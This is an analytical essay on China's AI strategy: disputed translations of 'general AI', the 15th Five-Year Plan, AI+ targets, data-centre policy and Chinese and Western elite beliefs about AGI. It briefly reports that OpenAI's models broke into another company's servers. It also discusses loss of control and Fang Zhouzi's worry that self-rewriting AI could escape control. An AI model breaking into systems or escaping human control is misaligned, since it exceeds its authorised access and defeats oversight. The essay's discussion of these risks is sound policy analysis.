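# China's national AI strategy and what Chinese and Western elites believe about AGI and the singularity

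## The dispute over China and AGI, and the terms it uses

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since then the country has put large sums into data centres, domestic chips and its own AI models. Analysts agree that the government treats AI as a priority, but they disagree about where Chinese leaders think the technology is heading. Many American executives and officials expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, within years. The dispute is over whether the people who run China's state, laboratories and AI companies share that expectation. Two Washington think tanks give opposite answers. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the view in its title, while AEI's *China’s AI Strategy*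 argues that Beijing puts adoption first. Both cite the same April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, as evidence.

The question matters because American arguments for developing AI quickly use the premise that China will not slow down. After the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). If Chinese leaders are not trying to reach AGI first, the premise supports these arguments less than the people making them suppose, because a country can develop AI as fast as it can without racing for AGI.

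### What the terms mean

AGI has no agreed definition in either country. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes it as a system that can do more than 80% of what humans can do, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Zhu Songchun, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, sets a stricter standard. In an interview with Yuan in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that AGI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions according to its own values.

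Zhu also thinks AGI already exists in infant form. In remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he called Tong Tong the first AGI agent and dismissed most company talk of AGI as fundraising. Tong Tong is a simulated child who started out in one virtual room and now runs errands in a virtual town. Zhu and the head of an American laboratory could therefore both say that AGI is close while disagreeing about almost everything else.

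Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so an American official who praises "Super Intelligence" may be referring only to chatbots.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The singularity is a supposed point after which AI-driven change is too fast for people to foresee or steer. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea in a 1993 essay, in which he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil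 brought it to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted the singularity for 2045.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means AI acting against human intent in ways people cannot stop or correct. It can lead to either outcome, but it can also happen on a scale too small to kill anyone.

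These terms and concepts also circulate in China. Yu's (2026) column on the Sina Finance website, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to human survival and frontier AI research"), takes its definition of existential risk from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and describes an intelligence explosion in which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year or less. The column is not evidence that anyone in government accepts these concepts.

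### One Chinese phrase, two translations

Chinese policy texts use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), word for word "general artificial intelligence". Translators turn it into "AGI" or into "general-purpose AI", and their choice can decide what a policy appears to want. The standard example comes from April 2023, when the published summary of a Politburo meeting included the clause 要重视通用人工智能发展. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, identifies it as the first time a Politburo summary had promoted such systems. The clause has two defensible English versions:

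- "We must take the development of artificial general intelligence seriously."
- "We must take the development of general-purpose AI seriously."

The Politburo may have meant AGI, which was OpenAI's ambition, or it may have wanted more general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, then five months old. Such systems do many jobs, whereas older AI did one, such as recognising faces. A ministry that funded a decent all-round chatbot would have fully carried out an instruction to develop general-purpose AI, but barely begun on one to develop AGI. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) gave its English-language readers the AGI interpretation.

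Specialists at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagree about whether the Chinese term means "AGI". The translator of the centre's English version of Yuan chose "general purpose AI", explaining in a note that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two of the centre's China analysts, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms interchangeable, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They added that Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the same concept.

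The translator's generalisation fits poorly with the article it accompanies, because Zhu's three requirements go well beyond a versatile chatbot. But the bracketed "AGI" that Hannas and Chang found is weaker evidence than it seems, because an author who adds the English label may be using it loosely, as many English speakers do.

The Chinese press did not settle the matter in 2023 either. According to ChinaTalk, a *People's Daily* article that summer explained the Politburo's phrase by contrasting it with specialised AI, and said the technology was at an early stage. This supports the general-purpose translation. A definition in the state-run *Economic Daily*, quoted by Heide, included "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is closer to AGI.

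Context is a better guide to the phrase's meaning than a dictionary. If a text contrasts the phrase with specialised AI, "general-purpose AI" is the safer translation. If the writer uses another term for the large models already on sale, "AGI" becomes more likely. This is why Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, finds the AGI translation harder to dismiss in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. Participants in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* still disagreed about it.

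Chinese also has a separate term for AI beyond human level, *chaoji rengong zhineng* (超级人工智能, "super AI"). In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue in the *People's Daily*, Peng and Zeng (2026) distinguish it from *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A reader who finds only the latter in a policy text has no reason to infer that it means superintelligence. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the usual translation of "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

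### Four beliefs that people run together

Much of the English-language argument turns on whether Chinese leaders are "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines this piece of slang as the belief that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is possible and likely within years, which in turn justifies investing heavily in it. That is already three claims, and the debate about safety brings in another. They are easier to test apart:

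- AGI is possible.
- AGI is near.
- AGI is dangerous.
- Governments should organise policy around AGI.

Anyone who expects AGI soon must also think it is possible, but otherwise a person can hold any of these views and reject the rest.

Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, has called today's most powerful AI "far from AGI" and said that we do not yet know how to get there. In these remarks he leaves open the possibility of AGI but denies that it is close, and he takes no position on its dangers or on policy.

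Many Chinese companies may believe that AGI is near but not dangerous. It is only an impression, but jacquesthibs thinks they are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. An executive with this view expects machines about as capable as people, but not machines that are far more capable. Most scenarios of human extinction involve the latter, so such an executive can forecast AGI for next year without worrying about extinction.

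People can also fear AI without believing in AGI. One argument in ChinaTalk's staged debate is that people who do not believe in truly transformative AI have no reason to worry about existential risk, so Chinese warnings must reflect a belief in AGI. The science writer Fang Zhouzi is a counterexample, at least for catastrophe short of extinction. Fang (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How dangerous is AI really?"), attributes the fear of extinction by superintelligence to too much science fiction and denies that present AI is truly intelligent. Yet Fang thinks that AI that rewrites its own code without human input could escape control and cause a major disaster, and that this is becoming more likely.

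People who call AI "dangerous" can mean different things. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes Beijing's more immediate nightmare as people using AI to tear society apart. An official with that fear can call AI a grave threat without having rogue machines in mind. Other Chinese speakers talk explicitly about extinction. Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, told a forum in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and wiping them out has always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He gave no date, so his statement is evidence that he thinks AI is dangerous, but hardly any evidence that he thinks the danger is near.

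Of people's beliefs about AGI, those about policy most often diverge from the rest. The newsletter High Capacity finds a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, in which China would upend the balance of power if it reached AGI first. An official can accept that reasoning while giving AGI a one-in-ten chance this decade and having no fear of the machines themselves.

In China, the more common position is to accept that AI is dangerous but refuse to slow down. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, co-wrote a 2021 paper on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI, as ChinaTalk notes. On 2 December 2026, Gao told a Hong Kong forum that "Development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, the website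 of the Party journal *Qiushi* published a commentary that takes a similar position, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong, 2026). It argues that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but that refusing to develop AI is no answer to it.

This bears on the most common evidence about China. Qian reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argues that getting AI to everyone matters more than the grand narrative of AGI. Gong is ranking priorities. The statement counts against an AGI-centred policy, but it doesn't show how soon Gong expects AGI.

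### Who makes Chinese AI policy, and who the elites are

The Party sets the direction and the state works out the details. The Party centre includes General Secretary Xi Jinping, the 24-member Politburo, and specialised bodies such as the Central Science and Technology Commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, issues national plans such as the 2017 AI plan, and the legislature adopts the five-year plan outline, which sets national priorities. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs industrial programmes, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services. In 2023, Baidu waited months for the licence it needed to open its chatbot to the public.

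Local governments do much of the promoting and have room to interpret central policy. Heide found that within weeks of the Politburo's 2023 sentence, Beijing's city government had published two documents on "general artificial intelligence", with plans to pool computing power and data for local model developers and to study alternative routes to general AI. The industry ministry's call for projects listed the same phrase as a funding focus beside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and the projects it described aimed at data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips, by ChinaTalk's account. The officials who wrote the call either meant general-purpose AI or had little idea how much computing power American laboratories thought AGI would take.

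Elites on each side need to be divided into four groups: top political leaders, officials and advisers, leading scientists, and heads of AI companies. These groups may disagree even within one country. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese founders dream of AGI while policymakers put practical gains first, and that asking whether "China" is racing wrongly treats the country as unified. Comparing Anthropic's chief executive with a Chinese vice premier would mostly show how the views of company heads differ from those of political leaders.

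Some people belong to two groups. Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun are both scientists, but Gao also sits on a national advisory committee on AI, and Zhu is also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national political advisory body. It matters which role they were speaking in.

### How much authority a Chinese source carries

Chinese texts about AI differ enormously in whom they commit. From most to least authoritative, the order is roughly this:

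1. Politburo readouts (the official summaries of its meetings), five-year plan outlines, and directives from the Party leadership and the State Council.
2. Ministry rules and local government measures.
3. Editorials and institutional commentaries in the *People's Daily* and articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal.
4. Articles that scholars sign in Party outlets.
5. Speeches and interviews by scientists, and statements by companies.

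Central directives rank above all other orders and carry the collective authority of the whole leadership, according to *Ambiguity and Clarity in China’s Adaptive Policy Communication*. Readouts of Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures the leadership for most of two hours, also rank high because so much preparation goes into them. ChinaTalk reports that one lecturer prepared for over three months and that a session can take three dress rehearsals. The sessions are usually meant to settle and publicize the leader's existing view. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is the readout of the April 2025 session on AI. Helen Toner observed in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that the terms AGI and superintelligence do not appear in it. The omission is unlikely to be an accident in a text prepared so carefully,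 but it could reflect caution about what to publish, since the Party releases a summary of Xi's remarks and not the lecture or the discussion.

It is harder to judge how much authority an article in the Party press carries. According to The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms with Chinese Characteristics* (2017), *People's Daily* editorials once carried the Party line to a captive readership, and the Party developed a system of pseudonymous commentaries as the editorials lost their audience. A pen name can thus carry more authority than a real one. When *Qiushi* published a warning about an intelligence explosion in November 2026, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though jacquesthibs acknowledges that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

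Signed articles rank lower, even in Party journals. Yang Jianlei's contribution to *Hongqi Wengao*'s *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?", 2026) describes AI in Marxist terms as a new tool of production and denies that people want "another mind" independent of humans. The editors had invited three scholars to approach the subject from different angles, so Yang's essay shows what a scholar may say in a Party journal but does not bind the Politburo.

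Counting how often a phrase appears is a poor substitute for this kind of grading. If a hundred local documents contain *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the offices that wrote them may only have copied the same sentence. RAND gives three signs of a *tifa*, an official formulation that embodies a political judgement: Party media repeat it word for word, it traces back to Party leaders or institutions, and it appears in Party documents. Its importance does not depend on how often a speech repeats it.

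A plan outline has authority because it commits the whole government, but it is a collective text and doesn't reveal any particular person's expectations. Company heads do state their own expectations, often with money at stake. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, argues that Eddie Wu really believes in AGI. The editor who introduced the column also thought Wu sounded sincere, but suspected that the jump in Alibaba's share price explained more.

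## National plans and what they say about general AI

China's national policy on AI starts from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. The plan has goals for three dates, each with a technical standard and a minimum size for the industry.

| By | Technical goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
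| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and a world-leading level in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | A world-leading level overall, with China as the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

English translations of the last goal usually use "the world's primary" centre, but "a major centre" is defensible too, because Chinese has no articles and 主要 can also mean "major".

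In both versions, the goal is to lead other countries, whatever the technology can do by then. If American companies had AGI in 2030, China would need it too, but if nobody had it, China could meet the goal with better factory robots and medical software. Heide notes that the 2017 plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems, even though Chinese interest in companies such as OpenAI was growing steadily. The plan strongly suggests that the State Council wanted China to lead in AI, but it gives very little reason to think the council expected AGI.

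### The Politburo's sentence and Beijing's response

General AI reached the top of the Party in April 2023, when it appeared in the readout of the Politburo's regular spring review of the economy. The readout's translation is disputed, and "general AI" is Heide's fairly neutral rendering of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The full sentence calls for attaching importance to developing general AI, creating an ecosystem for innovation, and attaching importance to preventing risks. The sentence directly before it is about electric vehicles, charging posts and the power grid.

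The members were apparently treating general AI as a growth industry. That fits "general-purpose AI" somewhat better than "AGI", although a leadership newly interested in AGI might have put it in the same place. The phrase "attach importance to" (重视) came with no target, budget or responsible ministry. ChatGPT already met the definition of general AI that the *People's Daily* gave that summer.

Local governments supplied the details. Beijing's two documents, a set of measures to promote general AI and a partnership plan for the industry, mostly address shortages. One describes the need for computing power as "urgent" (紧迫), according to Heide. The city planned a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, which would pool and subsidise computing power for teams building large models. It also planned to draw on neighbouring Tianjin and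 Hebei. A parallel "data partnership" had nine initial members. The city also wanted regulators to assess the security of models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that could sway public opinion on a large scale.

Most of this would help anyone who wanted a better chatbot, but the research agenda also included basic theories of reasoning and of agentic behaviour (AI acting on its own towards a goal), and "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), the problem of getting AI to do what people actually want. Chatbot makers need alignment too, but the city's interest in other paradigms for general AI is hard to explain if it only wanted large language models. Heide saw a clear shift in the documents towards the approach of DeepMind and OpenAI, and is probably right about the officials who wrote them. But those officials work in a city with many of China's leading AI companies and institutes,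 and may have picked up the vocabulary from the researchers they fund, so the documents are weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

### AI+ and the 90% target

By 2025 national policy centred on AI+, which Premier Li Qiang had introduced in March 2024 in the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement to the legislature. In August 2025 the State Council issued "opinions", a type of directive, on carrying it out. They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and international cooperation.

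The State Council's opinions set targets for the penetration rate (普及率) of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Press reports often misquote these figures, saying that AI should reach 90% of the economy. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), uses nearly the same wording, with "AI terminals" in place of "intelligent terminals".

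"Terminals" here means devices such as AI phones and computers. The opinions don't define what the 90% is a percentage of. Chinese statisticians use the same word for internet access, where it means the share of the population that is online, so the target is presumably for nine in ten people to use some AI device or application by 2030. If that is right, China could get much of the way there by replacing old phones. The government is already helping by including AI-powered devices in its 2026 consumer subsidies, according to the consultancy Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. The target shows that the State Council wants nearly everyone to use AI, but not how capable it thinks AI will be.

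Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80%. This is a different measure from the one used in China's 2027 target, so it does not show that the country passed that target a year early. The figure concerns industries, and it can be high even when most firms use AI for one minor job.

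AI+ is quite practical. The planning agency told state television in November 2026 that it would use real-world applications to drive technical innovation. It will start with work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult, such as mining, working at heights and disaster relief. China already has more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies test AI for a particular industry and turn the results into standards.

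A planner who was sure that one general system would soon do all these jobs would have less reason to spend years on standards for each industry, so the standards are evidence that the planning agency doesn't expect AGI soon. The evidence is weak, because American companies that do expect AGI soon also sell tools to hospitals and banks.

Even people who work on AGI promote AI+ in official settings. Zhu Songchun, the scientist with the demanding definition of AGI, presents People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Zhu describes AI there as a strategic technology spreading through the economy and society at unprecedented speed. This description gives no indication that Zhu thinks AGI already exists in infant form.

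### General AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan outline

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The outline has 62 chapters, and most of the material on AI is in chapters 12 to 14.

Chapter 12 covers the inputs to AI. Its first section covers computing power, including a feasibility study for very large clusters. The third covers data, including a national inventory of data resources, collections of text for training, and high-quality datasets for fields such as energy, transport, manufacturing and health. Trivium China considers the data provisions very important because the Chinese state holds enormous amounts of data that private companies cannot easily access.

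General AI comes up in the second section, on models and algorithms. The official Chinese text reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". This clause ends a sentence that first encourages work on multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence (robots) and swarm intelligence. The next sentence is about developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside models for single industries. Qian finds the "AGI" translation hard to dismiss because the text uses this separate term for systems like ChatGPT so close to the clause on general AI.

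EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation made for a project on Chinese legal reform, renders the clause as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "actively", and it doesn't mark the plural, so "pathways" is not evidence that the drafters had several routes in mind.

Chapter 13 is about putting AI to use. Its opening sentence commits the government to carrying out AI+ in full and seizing the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications. A box describes the six AI+ fields, with examples such as AI companions, AI teachers, diagnostic tools for local clinics, and robots for jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. Under science, it lists quantum technology, life sciences, new materials, new energy and 6G as fields where AI should speed up research. AI research itself, the field that matters for an intelligence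 explosion, is not listed, though the list ends with "and other fields". Chapter 14 covers data rights, AI law, risk management and international cooperation.

Elsewhere in the outline, the drafters use "commanding heights" for science and technology as a whole, not only for applications. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics points to military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions". Chorzempa finds the framing strikingly similar to that of the US government's AI Action Plan.

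Chinese planners choose their verbs carefully, and they use a weak one for general AI. The table compares it with other verbs in the same document.

| Subject | Chinese verb | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ | 全面实施 | fully implement |
| AI theory and core technologies | 加快突破 | speed up breakthroughs |
| Fault-tolerant universal quantum computer | 研制 | develop |
| Brain-inspired general intelligence system | 构建 | build |
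| Very large computing clusters | 论证建设 | study the feasibility of building |
| General AI | 探索 | explore |
| Spring and autumn school holidays | 探索推行 | explore introducing |

The outline makes firm promises about other speculative technologies, including a quantum computer and nuclear fusion, for which it plans experiments with burning plasma. Trivium China notes that it also includes AI agents, which had become popular only in the few months before the outline came out. The drafters' brevity about general AI was therefore probably a choice.

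The brain-inspired system in the table comes from a box on frontier science in chapter 8, which contains the words 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This phrase comes at the end of an item mostly about brain function and brain disease. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, describes the clause in chapter 12 as the closest the plan gets to mentioning AGI, but the chapter 8 phrase has a stronger verb. Brain-inspired general intelligence is an established line of research in China. When a team led from Tsinghua University presented its brain-inspired Tianjic chip in *Nature* in 2019, the paper's title described the chip as a step towards artificial general intelligence. The chapter 8 item may therefore be there because neuroscientists lobbied for it, and it doesn't show that the leadership has a view on AGI. But analysts who discuss only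 the chapter 12 clause leave out half of the evidence.

The outline sets no numerical targets for these AI goals. The 20 main indicators in its first box include forest coverage, life expectancy and grain capacity, but not AI. The closest indicator is the digital economy's core industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. This target is only "anticipatory", while the one for forest coverage is binding. Neither the box nor the chapters on AI include the AI+ percentages of 2025.

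### Why counting mentions is weak evidence

Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the outline, compared with six in the 2021 five-year plan. People quote this statistic more than any other to show that AI has moved to the centre of Chinese policy. That conclusion is surely right, but the count adds little evidence for it.

Much of the increase comes from layout. The title and six headings of the box on AI+ each contain the word 人工智能 (AI), and those seven mentions alone are more than in the whole of the 2021 plan. The earlier plan also came out twenty months before ChatGPT, when few governments' strategies would have mentioned AI many times. The count also misses some references to AI, because the drafters often use other names for it, such as "digital-intelligent technology" (数智技术) and "intelligent computing" (智算).

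Above all, the total combines everything the state might want from AI. One of the 52 mentions is about general AI and another is about phones. Two specialists had opposite impressions of the outline's emphasis. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that AI had become "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the business magazine Caixin, found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 best language models on one index. Both could be right if Triolo means how widely the government wants to use AI and Chen means how excited it sounds about the technology.

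### What the outline contains on military AI

In EUCLERA's translation, the two chapters on defence use "intelligent" and never "AI", so they add nothing to the count. They call for the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for the stage of modernisation that follows mechanisation and computer networks. They also call for quickly developing "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and ways to counter an enemy's. Another passage discusses making it easier for the military to adopt advanced civilian technology. In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Nishanth P (2026) interprets this as an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and networks, which seems fair.

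Drones and command networks are far from AGI. The outline assigns the task of keeping the global strategic balance to the strategic deterrence forces, which in China are mainly nuclear. This is mild evidence that the leadership does not share Washington's "race to the bomb" view of AGI, since a government would be very unlikely to announce an AGI programme of that kind in a published chapter on defence, even if it had one.

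### A first commitment or a hedge

Trivium China describes the clause in chapter 12 as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. This leaves out the Politburo's 2023 sentence, which uses the same Chinese phrase but comes from the summary of a meeting on the economy. Heide's observation that earlier documents mentioned general systems "rarely" also suggests there may have been earlier references. With those qualifications, the claim holds, and a phrase the Politburo had used once in a meeting summary is now part of a plan that binds the whole government until 2030.

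The same consultancy also calls the clause a hedge. It suggests that Beijing may doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The brain-inspired system in chapter 8 supports the first explanation, since it is another route that the state intends to fund.

Costigan prefers the translation "general-purpose AI" and thinks the clause allows companies to discuss and work on AGI, but that it should not become the country's only approach to AI. Costigan adds that the 2026 Government Work Report omits AGI, and infers that the topic is important enough for the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the one-year plan. The long timeline of basic research does not explain the omission by itself, because work reports do include distant technologies, such as quantum technology and 6G in 2025. The 2026 report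 instead included AI+, open-source models and what People's Daily Online calls a new form of the intelligent economy.

On balance, the wording is more a hedge than a commitment, because the verb is weak and the clause has no target, project or agency attached to it. Still, officials who thought AGI was a fantasy, or merely a slogan for raising money, would not have needed the clause. Most likely, the drafters considered general AI possible and worth some research, but either disagreed about how to achieve it or did not know.

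### From plans to beliefs

In practice, a clause like this gives permission to spend. Beijing's city government had needed no more than the Politburo's one vague sentence in 2023. A mayor or laboratory director who wants money for AGI research can now cite the five-year plan, and so can a bank that lends to them. Some Chinese banks were already aiming to expand their loans to innovative companies by about 30%, according to Triolo. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argued in the same forum that the state rarely tells firms which models to build, but makes some choices cheaper, and that firms make those choices before anyone requires it.

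The tone of a plan is a poor guide to how much will happen. Jeremy Wallace, who studies China at Johns Hopkins University, describes Chinese plans for clean energy as "under promise, over deliver". China added about 950 gigawatts of solar power between 2021 and 2025, far more than the plan for those years had suggested. Chen's "subdued" tone on AI could come before a similar boom. Plans can also promise more than they deliver, and Ben Murphy of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology finds the new plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

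The big items in the plan also don't show whether the government expects AGI. A government would want computing power, chips, data and engineers whether it expected AGI by 2030 or only wanted better factories.

The economic indicators look like better evidence about timelines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2026 that something equivalent to AGI could arrive within 12 to 24 months, which would put it in the first two years of the plan. The outline targets urban unemployment below 5.5% and growth "within a reasonable range", and repeats the aim of doubling GDP per head between 2020 and 2035, or about 4.7% growth a year. These targets would suit an ordinary economy, which suggests that the planners were not working on Amodei's assumptions, at least on paper. But official forecasters in most countries also leave AGI out of their tables, so the omission is much clearer evidence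 that Beijing differs from Amodei than that it differs from Washington.

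## Data centres: state planning and company spending

Data centres cost far more than plans, so spending on them should be better evidence of what people expect from AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are on course to spend over $700 billion in 2026, several times as much as their Chinese rivals. But the Chinese state and Chinese companies build data centres for different reasons, and a company can spend less for reasons unrelated to its beliefs, so the gap alone doesn't show that Chinese elites don't believe in AGI.

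### How the state steers construction

The main state programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (东数西算), began in 2022. Most Chinese companies and internet users are in the east, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. Planners therefore chose eight hubs for data centres. Four serve the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu–Chongqing, and the others are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Work that can tolerate a short delay, such as training a model or storing backups, can be done in the west. A voice assistant has to respond at once, so its servers should be near its users.

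The government also wants to link the country's data centres into one network. Each centre reports its spare capacity to a shared platform, which sends customers' jobs to idle machines. The platform is on trial and monitors over 60% of national computing power, according to a state television report in National Business Daily's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* ("First all-Chinese 100,000-card AI supercluster goes into service", 2026). Allocating jobs is harder than monitoring capacity, because some customers' software runs only on one maker's chips. Distance is also a problem, and the Peng Cheng Laboratory is developing a hair-thin, four-channel optical fibre for a 1,000-kilometre link between Shenzhen and Guizhou.

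Other measures lower the price of computing. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Many cities issue computing vouchers (算力券), which small companies use to pay part of the bill when they rent time at an approved data centre. The city then reimburses the centre. The five-year plan outline also supports compute leasing and government purchases of computing services, as Paul Triolo noted in the DigiChina forum.

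These measures are better suited to spreading AI than to racing for AGI. A voucher may let a medical software company train a small model, but a laboratory that needs 100,000 chips in one place gains little from vouchers or from spare machines scattered across six provinces. The officials who designed these measures seem to think of computing power as a utility, like water or electricity.

The state also doesn't plan to pay for most of the network. Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center, part of the planning agency, expects the network to bring in 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from non-government investors. The four American companies plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone.

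### Why local governments built too much

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators. They often ignored the capacity of the local grid, the supply of renewable power and the level of demand. State-owned companies and government agencies made the problem worse by running their own small data centres instead of renting from large cloud providers. These small centres need the same scarce chips as the large providers but use them less efficiently.

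Figures on how much of this capacity is in use are unreliable. Reuters reported in July 2025 that data centres were running at only 20–30% of capacity. This roughly matches Chinese media reports, cited earlier by *MIT Technology Review*, that up to 80% of newly built capacity was idle. These figures are estimates from people in the industry, not measurements, and they predate the rise in demand from AI agents in 2026.

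Schaefer also cites a state-backed think tank's "cloud utilization rate" of about 28% for China and 60% for the United States. This rate seems to measure how far organisations have moved their work to the cloud, so it doesn't mean that 72% of Chinese chips are idle.

Under the new plan, local governments are to build data centres in an "orderly" way, which gives Beijing more control over where capacity goes. Schaefer thinks American export controls prompted this concern with waste. The state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips, but it can make fuller use of the ones China already has.

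The glut of data centres is almost no evidence of what Chinese officials believe about AGI, because a mayor who builds an unwanted data centre to meet a target would have built a battery factory if the target had been for batteries.

### From 1,024 chips to 100,000

In a debate staged by ChinaTalk in early 2025, the sceptic said that the industry ministry's 1,024-chip "AGI" projects were negligible compared with American clusters, and that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips.

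That is no longer true. On 10 July 2026 the supercomputer maker Sugon announced that it had completed the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards (circuit boards that each carry AI chips), according to a promotional article, China.com's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* ("Sugon 8000 completed", 2026). The cluster is in Zhengzhou, and the planning agency confirmed in August that it was in service. Sugon and a Beijing institute that applies AI to science have started work on a second system of this size. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) reports that the cloud provider JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads announced a commercial cluster in September, also of 100,000 chips.

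Sugon finished its machine only four months after the five-year plan outline called for a feasibility study, so construction must have begun well before the plan. Either the drafters had a bigger cluster in mind, or they were proposing something engineers were already building. The outline doesn't specify how many chips make a cluster "very large".

The Sugon 8000 appears to be a shared facility for scientists rather than a machine for building AGI. National Business Daily reports that it runs more than 300 kinds of computing task in 26 fields, including new materials and drugs. It can also do the high-precision arithmetic needed for physical simulations but not for language models, and a builder interested only in AGI would have little reason to pay for that. Sugon boasts that over 70 applications have run on 10,000 cards, a tenth of the machine. JD Cloud wants more computing power for supply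 chains, robots and industrial customers, as well as for training large models.

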